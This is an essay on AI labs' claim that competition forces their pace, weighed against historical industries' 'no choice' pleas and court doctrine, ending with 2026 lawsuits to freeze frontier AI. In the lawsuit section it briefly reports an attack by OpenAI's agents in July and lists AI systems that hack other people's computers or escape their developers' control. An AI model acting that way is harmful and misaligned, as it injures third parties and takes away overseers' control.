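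David Robinson, by contrast, had worked on safety. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in early October and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

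Robinson's former job shows why safety work doesn't automatically clear someone of complicity. Reports like his help outsiders understand a model's risks, but they also help a company launch it. Yoshua Bengio made a similar complaint on 8 October, when he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He wrote that safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and that they sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepted that there are good reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

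Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. In a post the day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger agreed with him about the danger and added that the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web interprets his decision to mean that he thinks stopping would leave frontier AI development to whoever worries least. Hubinger didn't give that reason in the post, and he had another possible reason to stay, since he leads the team that is trying to solve the problem. He had earlier written in *evhub's shortform*, a forum thread about what Anthropic should do, that he'd already heard the suggestion that it should "just shut down" and did not find it very useful. People replied that the company should at least call on policymakers to stop or delay AGI.

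Kutz's principle makes Hubinger accountable for what Anthropic builds, but he can be accountable and still have a good justification, so the principle doesn't settle who was right. His justification is stronger than a pretraining researcher's would be, because his work is meant to reduce the danger and his public warning carried more weight coming from a current employee. It would weaken if Anthropic ignored his advice or discouraged him from speaking. So someone who stays to have influence should be able to name decisions she has changed, and should decide in advance what would make her leave. Otherwise she can go on hoping for influence as long as she works there.

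A resignation can also do more than withdraw one person's work. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and it prompted Hubinger and Marks to say publicly what they believed. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after the post. But the employees' statement and Pachocki's essay had come earlier, so the timing is weak evidence that one resignation changed Amodei's mind.

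Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed at Anthropic, said many safety researchers feel trapped between giving way to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. He found another option by moving to METR, whose evaluators now see Anthropic's work from the inside without having to help build its models. If labs start keeping their strongest models for internal use, as Mills says some lab staff are considering, outsiders will know even less about what those models can do. Access like METR's would then matter more, and expanding it would reduce researchers' need to stay at a lab to see what it is building.

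## Earlier industries that said competitors left them no choice

Slave traders, mill owners, aircraft makers and bankers all said competition left them no choice, long before AI executives did. We know what their rivals later did, so we can check how much of that claim was true.

### "France will take it up"

On 12 May 1789 William Wilberforce, the MP for Yorkshire, asked the House of Commons to abolish Britain's trade in enslaved Africans. The Peel Web's *Debates on the slave trade* reproduces part of the debate. Wilberforce said many people had "much dwelt upon" the argument that France would take up the trade if Britain gave it up, and he called that argument weak and absurd.

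He replied that this was no defence of a wicked trade, because the same reasoning would allow people to "rob, murder, and commit any crime" that somebody else would otherwise commit. He also doubted that France would expand its trade. He thought France would stop if Britain did, so if Britain carried on, it would share the guilt for France's trade as well as its own. If France did expand, he said, it would pay more for captives than Britain did, lose its sailors to disease and probably have to buy its trade goods from British manufacturers.

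The members who spoke against Wilberforce warned of economic harm. Alderman Newnham said abolition would make the City of London "one scene of bankruptcy and ruin", and preferred to regulate the trade. Lord Penrhyn said it would threaten £70 million of West Indian mortgages and destroy a training ground for seamen. Mr Cruger thought that merchants who had long relied on the law deserved compensation. Wilberforce had already answered the point about seamen with figures collected by the campaigner Thomas Clarkson from ships' muster rolls. Of 3,170 sailors who left Liverpool on 88 slave ships in 1787, 642 died or were lost.

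Wilberforce wanted to spread the blame beyond the merchants. "We are all guilty," he said in one version of his 1789 abolition speech, adding that nobody should clear himself by blaming others. Parliament kept no official record at the time, and Carey shows in *William Wilberforce's 1789 Abolition Speech* how much the published reports differed.

The rivalry with France was real in 1789. French ships, subsidised by the crown, were carrying tens of thousands of captives a year. But in 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, rose in revolt, and from 1793 Britain and France were at war. In 1806 the abolitionists used the rivalry to argue against the trade. They persuaded Parliament to stop British traders from supplying captives to foreign colonies, since supplying them in wartime looked like helping the enemy. That ended a large part of the British trade, and Parliament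 banned the rest in 1807. Denmark's ban had taken effect in 1803, and the American one followed in 1808.

Parliament made slave trading a felony in 1811. According to *The History of the Rise*, Global Grey's edition of Clarkson's history of the campaign, that law ended the trade in British territory while foreign states carried on. They did so for decades, and roughly a quarter of all the Africans taken to the Americas in the Atlantic trade crossed after 1807, mostly in Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish ships. French traders also resumed after the war. The trade's defenders were therefore right that others would continue, though France was not the main one, and Wilberforce was too hopeful about how soon other countries would follow Britain.

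Neither London nor Liverpool went bankrupt after Britain abolished its slave trade. British sugar planters did lose ground to Cuba and Brazil, which kept importing captives. Britain also spent heavily on making other countries stop, through treaties, bribes and a naval squadron that freed about 150,000 people. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the whole effort cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. Britain could hardly have pressed Brazil to stop while its own ships still carried slaves.

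### Children in the cotton mills

In 1900 about a quarter of the workers in the cotton mills of the American South were under 16. Northern states such as Massachusetts had stricter laws. In the late 1890s the Arkwright Club, which represented New England textile companies, blamed its members' troubles on Southern mills' longer hours and cheaper labour. This competition gave each state a reason to wait for the others to tighten their laws first.

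Congress tried to end this in 1916 with the Keating–Owen Act. Bill of Rights Institute's *Hammer v. Dagenhart 1918* explains that the act barred factories from shipping goods to other states if they employed children under 14, or employed 14- and 15-year-olds at night, for more than eight hours a day or for more than six days a week. Roland Dagenhart, who worked in a North Carolina mill with his two teenage sons, sued to keep them in their jobs. An association of Southern mill owners, led by the trade publisher David Clark, organised and paid for the case.

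According to *Hammer v. Dagenhart 1918*, the government's lawyers argued that individual states could not protect children because they feared losing business to other states, so only a federal law that applied to everyone would work. ABA Journal's *June 3, 1918* reports that Clark's group answered that making goods was not commerce, so Congress had no power over it. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the mill owners by five votes to four. It held that Congress could not use its power over trade "to equalize the economic conditions in the States" and so prevent unfair competition between them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, saying that civilised countries agreed about the evil of child labour more than about almost anything else.

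The ruling left the states in the position the government had described. Congress then taxed companies that used child labour, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress next proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it. By the mid-1920s the South had overtaken New England in cotton manufacturing. The South's lower adult wages and newer mills explain much of that, so a Massachusetts mill owner who blamed child labour laws for his losses was only partly right.

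In July 1933, during the Depression, the cotton industry agreed to a code under a new federal recovery law, and the code banned workers under 16 from every mill at once. Franklin Roosevelt said of child labor in a radio talk that month that "no employer acting alone was able to wipe it out", because an employer or state that tried could not compete with the rest. His account supports the claim that competition left employers no choice, but it omits that mill owners had spent years in court fighting a rule that would have bound them all. Giving up child workers was also easier by then, since millions of adults were desperate for jobs.

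The Supreme Court struck down the recovery law in 1935. In 1938 Congress again banned the shipment of goods made with child labour. Annenberg Classroom's *Federal Power To Regulate Interstate Commerce Interpreted Narrowly* records that the Court upheld the 1938 act in United States v. Darby in 1941 and overruled its 1918 decision. The Court now accepted that Congress could stop companies from using poor working conditions to undercut competitors in other states. Dagenhart's son Reuben, by then a grown man who weighed 105 pounds and had no education, had told a reporter in the 1920s that he would have been better off if his father had lost.

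### Lockheed's payments abroad

The American aircraft maker Lockheed admitted on 1 August 1975 that it had made secret payments to win foreign sales. The Harvard Crimson's *Bribery Overseas* (1975) reports that it had denied this until its auditors refused to certify its accounts. Lockheed said that some sales required the payments, and that disclosing the details could put several hundred million dollars of foreign orders at risk. Its chairman, Daniel Haughton, said only that business was done that way, not that the payments were right. Lockheed badly needed the sales. Time's *Lockheed's Defiance* (1975) reports that it owed nearly $1 billion and depended on government loan guarantees, and that its foreign sales had grown from $146 million in 1970 to $650 million in 1974. At least $22 million had gone to foreign officials and political organisations, and Time wrote that Lockheed's statement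 "sounded almost like an assertion of the right to bribe".

In October 1975 Senator Frank Church, whose subcommittee had exposed many of the payments, told another Senate panel that companies said they had "no choice but to go along with the system of payoffs". He doubted this, for reasons recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Protecting the Ability of the United States to Trade Abroad* (1975). One American aircraft company had paid more than $100 million in agents' fees in a single country to sell a plane that had no competitor. When he asked American companies which foreign rivals paid bribes, they could not give him a specific case. The companies had also hidden their own payments behind false accounts and Swiss banks, which they would not have needed to do if everyone accepted the practice.

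In Japan, Lockheed could truthfully blame competition, but not foreign competition. *Lockheed* (Church, 1976) describes how the company's president, Carl Kotchian, checked into a Tokyo hotel in August 1972 and began the dealings that later became Japan's biggest post-war scandal. He was trying to sell the TriStar airliner to All Nippon Airways. His main rival was the DC-10, which McDonnell Douglas built in California, so an American law would have bound both companies.

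Other sales fit the plea better. At the October hearing, Senator Abraham Ribicoff quoted a newspaper report that Lockheed had agreed to pay no more bribes and had then lost an airliner contract in India. Lockheed said the French company that won the contract had given $1.5 million to the ruling party. Whether or not that was true, foreign companies did pay bribes, and West Germany let its companies deduct them from their taxable income. A German finance official admitted on television that the deduction was morally indefensible, but feared that German companies would lose business to foreign competitors if Germany ended the deduction.

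American executives disagreed about what to do. Gulf Oil had made illegal political contributions in South Korea, and its chairman, Robert Dorsey, asked Congress to ban the practice outright because a law would make it easier to resist pressure from foreign officials. Haughton instead supported an international agreement that would also bind Lockheed's foreign competitors. This would be much easier on Lockheed than a ban, because the agreement could take years to negotiate and would apply only to future deals.

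According to Time's *A Tough Bribery Probe?*, Gerald Ford's White House warned that a bribery ban that applied only to American companies could put them at a disadvantage. No other country had a comparable law, but Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act anyway, and Jimmy Carter signed it on 19 December 1977 (Corporate Compliance Insights).

The evidence on lost business is mixed. In 1977, *Lockheed's Commission Payments to Obtain Foreign Sales*, a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found no sign that disclosing the bribes had hurt Lockheed's foreign sales, except perhaps in Japan. That finding concerned the effect of disclosure, not of the ban. Lockheed survived the scandal, though Haughton and Kotchian lost their jobs over it. In a GAO survey published in 1981, about 30% of the companies said they had lost business because of the ban. The marketing scholar John Graham found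 in 1984 that American exporters had not lost market share in countries known for corruption, but the economist James Hines found in 1995 that American companies had reduced their activity in such countries after 1977, including their aircraft sales. American companies probably lost some contracts because of the ban, but it did not drive them out of world trade.

Other countries took twenty years to follow. In 1988 Congress told the president to seek matching rules abroad, and in December 1997 more than thirty countries signed a convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that required them to make foreign bribery a crime. Germany kept its tax deduction for bribes until 1999. The argument continued even after countries had agreed on a common rule. In February 2025 Donald Trump paused enforcement of the 1977 act, saying it put American companies at a disadvantage.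 Prosecutors resumed enforcement four months later under narrower guidelines.

### "We're still dancing"

Charles Prince ran Citigroup, one of the world's largest banks, when credit began to tighten in 2007. That July he told the Financial Times that things would be complicated when the music stopped, but that while it played, "you've got to get up and dance. We're still dancing." CNN Money quotes the remark and adds that Citigroup's quarterly profit had fallen by 57% by October. The American government later owned a third of the bank.

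Prince was talking about loans to private-equity firms, as he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash (RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010)). People usually remember his words as a confession about mortgages. He said Citigroup could not have stopped making the private-equity loans on its own. According to Credit Writedowns' *Citigroup’s Chuck Prince confirms that risky behaviour drives out prudent*, he testified that "it would have been impossible" to tell his bankers that the bank was sitting out "and expect to have any people left". NZ Herald reported that he compared running a securities business to running a baseball team whose players have no contracts.

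Prince also said he had asked regulators to step in. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, similarly recalls in his memoir that Prince asked at a dinner in June 2007, about two weeks before the interview, whether the regulators could order the banks not to take so many risks. Both men told this story after the crash, but they had no obvious reason to invent the same one. If it is true, Prince asked for a common rule when it might still have helped, although he asked in private and Citigroup kept lending while it waited.

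The losses that ended Prince's career came from a different part of the bank. Citigroup had kept about $43 billion of "super senior" securities, the supposedly safest slices of investments built from risky home loans. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he says that nobody understood the danger, including the rating agencies, the regulators with offices inside Citigroup, and rivals whose leaders had traded for decades. He does not blame competition for these losses. He says he "would have sounded like a lunatic" if he had ordered his traders to sell, and that people 17 levels below him decided to keep the securities.

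In the same interview he says he turned down a deal with Ameriquest, a large subprime lender, and several purchases of poor loans. So he could refuse business he thought was bad, even while other banks were buying it. Asked whether he would have acted if he had known more, he said the difference between Citigroup and another bank was that "our guys didn't sell the super seniors".

Some of Prince's own staff had seen trouble in the mortgage business. Richard Bowen, a senior banker in Citigroup's consumer lending group, told the commission that the bank decided to "hold our nose" and buy weakly documented loans "if we want to stay in business". After he warned managers by email, Citigroup cut the staff he supervised from 220 people to 2 and reduced his bonus, according to New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015). When the commission's lawyer asked Prince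 about Bowen, he said he did not recognize the name. It is easier for a chief executive to believe that everyone missed the danger when his managers sideline the people who object.

Other banks did hold back. The Canadian bank Toronto-Dominion decided in 2005 to leave the complex structured products business, and JPMorgan Chase began to cut its exposure to subprime mortgages in late 2006. Each gave up fees for a year or more while the boom continued, but kept enough staff to operate. Their caution did not prevent the crash, but both avoided the worst losses, and in March 2008 JPMorgan was strong enough to buy its failing rival Bear Stearns.

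Prince resigned in November 2007. CNN Money says Citigroup forced him out, but he told the commission that nobody had asked him to go and that several directors had argued against it. He had kept nearly all the shares he ever received, and their price fell from more than $50 to $0.97. He later apologised that his management team, "starting with me", had not seen the collapse coming (HousingWire's *Former Citi Execs Did Not See Wave of Subprime Fallout Coming*). The commission concluded that the crisis "was avoidable" and blamed the bankers and the regulators, especially the Federal Reserve, which could have set standards for mortgages and did not (ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*).

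Regulators eventually gave banks something like the order Prince had asked for. In 2013 the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, which replaced looser guidance from 2001 on the kind of loans he had been talking about. The OCC and FDIC withdrew it on 5 December 2025 (Jacobs, *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*). They said that banks had lost much of this business to lenders outside the rules (White & Case, *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*), which suggests that a rule covering only some competitors can move a risk without reducing it.

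### Whose restraint held, and who wanted rules

| Case | Was the pressure real? | What happened to those who stopped early | What those who pleaded competition did about common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Yes, though France was not the main country to carry on | Britain paid heavily and its planters lost ground, but its ports prospered | Fought abolition and offered regulation instead |
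| Child labour | Yes, between states | Mills in stricter states lost business, partly for other reasons | Southern owners defeated the federal law, then accepted a ban in 1933 |
| Foreign bribery | In some sales; in others the rival was American or did not exist | American companies probably lost some contracts | Gulf asked for a US ban, Lockheed for an international agreement |
| Bank lending | Yes, for staff and market share | Cautious banks gave up fees, then did better than the rest | Prince asked regulators privately to intervene |

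The people who said competition left them no choice were usually right that others would continue, but much less reliable about what would happen to them if they stopped. Newnham expected London to go bankrupt, and Prince expected to lose all his bankers. An AI executive's forecast that his lab would collapse if it slowed down deserves similar suspicion, because he has a strong interest in believing it and rarely has to test it.

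Restraint lasted best when a government imposed it on all its own companies. Britain did this with the slave trade, and the United States with bribery, before their rivals agreed. Each then had a moral and a commercial reason to bring the others in. In 1975 Church predicted that acting first would make an international agreement more acceptable to other governments. He was eventually right, but agreement took twenty years on bribery and nearly sixty on the slave trade. Those delays are a reason to doubt that China would copy an American slowdown within months.

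The Southern mill owners had the weakest excuse because they fought the rule that would have ended the competition, as Bo, the trawler owner, did when he paid a lobbyist to block a catch limit. Dorsey had a better excuse because he asked for a ban that would bind Gulf at once, although he asked only after investigators had caught the company. Haughton's excuse is harder to judge. He may have sincerely wanted an international agreement, but it is also the safest thing to request for someone who wants nothing to change for several years. Of the AI companies' proposals, an American law that slowed every American lab is closer to Dorsey's request, while a global agreement that must include China before anyone slows down is closer to Haughton's.

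### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Wilberforce's remark about robbery and murder works because the slave trade was wrong no matter who carried it on or how carefully. Applying the remark to AI assumes that building powerful AI is also wrong whoever does it, which the critics have to prove. If building it carefully is permissible, the fact that others would build it carelessly may be a good reason to take part.

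The world would have lost almost nothing worth having if child labour or bribery had ended everywhere. Ending AI development might mean that people die of diseases it could have cured, and even a delay of a few years could have that effect. The harm from AI is also less certain than the harm from the slave trade. Wilberforce told the Commons that about one captive in eight died on the crossing, and he had witnesses. Nobody can give a comparable figure for deaths from superintelligence, and well-informed people put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

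These practices look more plainly wrong now than they did to many people at the time. Cruger could say in 1789 that every civilised nation practised the slave trade. But the victims never doubted that these practices were wrong, and the defenders had heard the evidence. It is also easy to pick cases in which the people who pleaded competition turned out to be wrong, because historians pay little attention to the harmless ones. Many manufacturers, for example, have bought useful machines because their competitors had them.

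Timing may also matter more in AI. An aircraft maker that lost a contract because a rival paid a bribe could compete for the next one. A lab or country that fell behind in developing self-improving AI might not get another chance, which would make the pressure stronger than what Lockheed faced. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because no one could reverse a loss of control over AI the way governments rescued the banks in 2008.

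Banking is the closest of the four cases to AI, because lending is useful, the danger was uncertain and experts disagreed about it. Prince's best defence was that he and nearly everyone around him had failed to see the disaster coming. Amodei and Altman cannot use that defence, because they have warned of an AI disaster for years.

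## How courts treat the plea that others left no choice

Charles Prince explained himself to a commission that could criticise him but not punish him. Judges who hear a similar plea must decide whether it changes the outcome of the case. Their answer depends on whether the defendant means that everyone in his trade does the same, that somebody forced him, or that the law forbids rivals from agreeing to stop.

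### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Two barges sank. Other tugs on the route had heard storm warnings from a government station and taken shelter. The captains of the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* missed the warnings because their own radios did not work and the company that owned the tugs had not supplied any.

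The company could say that most tug owners did not supply radios either. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, ruled against it in 1932. He reasoned that a reliable receiver cost little and that a tug pulling a string of barges needs early warning of bad weather. He accepted that a trade's usual practice is, in most cases, what a careful person would do. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that some precautions are so important that a court will require them even if everybody neglects them. In most negligence cases, American courts still treat following custom as evidence of due care, but a judge or jury can find the whole trade careless.

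Hand did not need to go that far. The trial judge had found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs, if one counted the captains' own sets, and Hand noted that one company did supply them. He wrote that where some owners had thought a radio necessary, the others were "too slack". So a careful competitor can make it harder for the rest to defend themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside the company. If another lab's model did damage that such evaluators would probably have prevented, that lab could not safely argue in its defense that most labs had none.

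Competition can still affect the result. In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a delay costs a lab $1 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 1%. The delay prevents $10 million in expected harm, so the lab should wait. If a court accepted that a rival would cause the same accident half the time anyway, the delay would prevent $5 million in expected harm, which is still more than it costs. But if the lab would also lose $6 million of sales to that rival, the delay would cost $7 million and the calculation would favour going ahead. An executive who argues this way has to prove it for each precaution and can't rely on a general claim about the race.

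Negligence suits also usually come after an injury, so they would be no use against a disaster that left nobody able to sue.

### Industrialists under a dictatorship

After the Second World War, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried the leaders of three German industrial groups for crimes that included using forced labour. Friedrich Flick ran a coal and steel group, Alfried Krupp's firm made steel and weapons, and IG Farben made chemicals. Many defendants pleaded necessity. They said the government had set their production quotas and assigned them the workers, and would have punished them for refusing.

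The pressure the defendants described came from a dictatorship that imprisoned and killed its opponents, not from market competition, and building AI is not comparable to enslaving people. The judgments still show how much the judges demanded of business leaders, even when the threat behind the plea was violence.

In December 1947 the Flick tribunal accepted the plea from four of the six defendants on the forced labour charge, though it convicted one of the four on other charges. It found that officials controlled the supply of workers and that a manager who obstructed them risked savage punishment. It rejected the plea from Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss because nobody had forced them to ask for more work. With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss had sought a bigger order for railway freight cars and had taken steps to get Russian prisoners of war to build them.

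The IG Farben tribunal turned this into a general rule in July 1948. A defendant could not plead necessity if he was responsible for the order he had obeyed, if he had gone beyond it, or if his part in the crime "was the result of his own initiative". The judges acquitted most of the directors on the forced labour charge and convicted five men, including managers of the plant the company built at Auschwitz. One judge, Paul Hebert, dissented because he thought the company had cooperated willingly and that more of its directors were guilty.

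The Krupp tribunal, which gave judgment the same week, was stricter. It found that the defendants' will had "coincided with the will of those from whom the alleged compulsion emanated" and had not been overpowered by the government. It also concluded from the evidence that the worst likely consequence of refusing was that the Krupp family would lose its plant and the managers their jobs. The tribunal did not think this could justify what the defendants had done to their workers, and it convicted eleven of the twelve.

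AI executives who plead competition also say they would lose their company or their position. The Krupp judges thought such losses far too small to excuse the defendants, but they were weighing them against certain and terrible harm to people the firm held captive. The rule about initiative applies more easily to AI companies, so a company's plea is much weaker when it seeks more capital and computing power than it needs to keep up.

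### When rivals agree to slow down

An executive may also say that he would gladly slow down with his rivals, but that the law forbids it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it.

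The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. The Society argued that price competition would lead to hasty work and dangerous bridges and buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the ban. It held that the rule of reason does not allow "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and said that anyone who thinks competition is bad for a particular industry has to persuade Congress.

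This is awkward for the AI companies, because their case for slowing down is that competition makes them careless. If five labs agreed that none would train a larger model before June, they could hardly defend the agreement without making that argument. They would have a better chance with an agreement to use the same safety tests, which might improve competition by helping customers compare their models.

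A case against American carmakers shows why judges are wary of safety agreements. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce smog. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, but the government said they had used it to make sure that none of them fitted cleaner equipment before the others were ready. They settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

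Unlike the carmakers, who allegedly slowed down the safety equipment, Amodei wants to slow down the dangerous product. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an agreement slows down safety work or the dangerous product, because much AI research improves both safety and capability.

Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the calls for a slowdown, filing a proposed class action in federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies mostly made this agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three labs publicly agreed with it. The subscribers also cite the July statement by lab employees as an earlier step. They say a slower pace makes paid subscriptions less valuable.

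Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. This may be the complaint's main weakness, because the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and several executives can approve of the same essay without promising one another anything.

The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Antitrust law can therefore explain why Amodei and Altman have not signed a pact, but not why their companies train their next models as fast as they do.

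### Lawful ways to cooperate

Companies can cooperate in several ways without breaking antitrust law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that they have more room to do so than the debate over a waiver suggests.

| Route | What it offers | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a government together for a rule | Courts protect joint lobbying, even for rules that reduce competition | The government may refuse |
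| A standard-setting body | Common tests and safety practices | Courts can still strike down a standard that unreasonably restrains competition |
| A Justice Department business review letter or an advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Advance notice of how the agency views a plan | It does not stop customers from suing |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | The government must sponsor and supervise it |
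| A new law | An exemption on whatever terms Congress chooses | Congress has to pass it |

In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. His answer weakens any later claim that antitrust law held OpenAI back, at least from the safety work it could do alone.

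Some people in Washington had tried to help before Amodei asked. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discussed a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Permission to work together on security is a smaller request than permission to slow down, because joint security work need not reduce what any company sells.

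Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration was hostile to the request. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors, though *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Critics of big business agreed with the administration, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

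Antitrust specialists were nearly as reluctant. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026), a politically mixed group of experts considered whether rivals who agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, because the Professional Engineers decision arguably rules that out.

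So the companies still lacked a clear legal way to agree on a slower pace by themselves. This supports Amodei's claim that he needs the government's help, and it is a real drawback of the administration's refusal. An executive who uses this legal obstacle as an excuse should be able to show that he applied for a review letter or supported a law that would have made an agreement unnecessary.

### The suit to stop frontier development

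On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the nonprofits want a judge to stop the race by barring the companies from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a court rather than agreeing among themselves to stop.

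The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post, lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
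- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The state's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, but the companies will probably still contest the argument.

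The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the leaders' own warnings. It quotes Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. It also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It includes Anthropic's warning, in an amended prospectus filed that same week, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

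Such statements can show that a company knew about a danger, which matters in nuisance cases. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in older homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was harmful. But that lead was already on the walls, and a chief executive's guess of a 25% chance of disaster is much weaker evidence of coming harm, particularly when he adds that careful work can prevent it. The nonprofits therefore also point to harm that has already happened, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. If courts do hold such warnings against the companies, other executives may keep quiet about the risks, which would leave the public worse informed.

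The nonprofits object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Nuisance law gives them some support. In 1884 Lorenzo Sawyer, a federal judge in California, ordered gold-mining companies to stop washing debris into rivers, where it had buried farmland and worsened floods. The waste from several mines had mixed together, but the court let a landowner sue the companies jointly, so none of them could avoid responsibility by blaming the others. In that case, however, the farms were already ruined, and the order could end the damage. An order against five American companies would not bind a Chinese lab, so a judge who has to weigh the benefits of a halt might still take the rival-nation claim seriously.

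In another case, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Claims Journal reported in November that Florida's request was still pending. The nonprofits' suit partly addresses Pusateri's objection because it names five companies.

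Meta declined to comment on that suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. On 13 November Bot Mutiny found no formal response from any defendant and no ruling. California normally gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the companies did not have to answer before mid-December.
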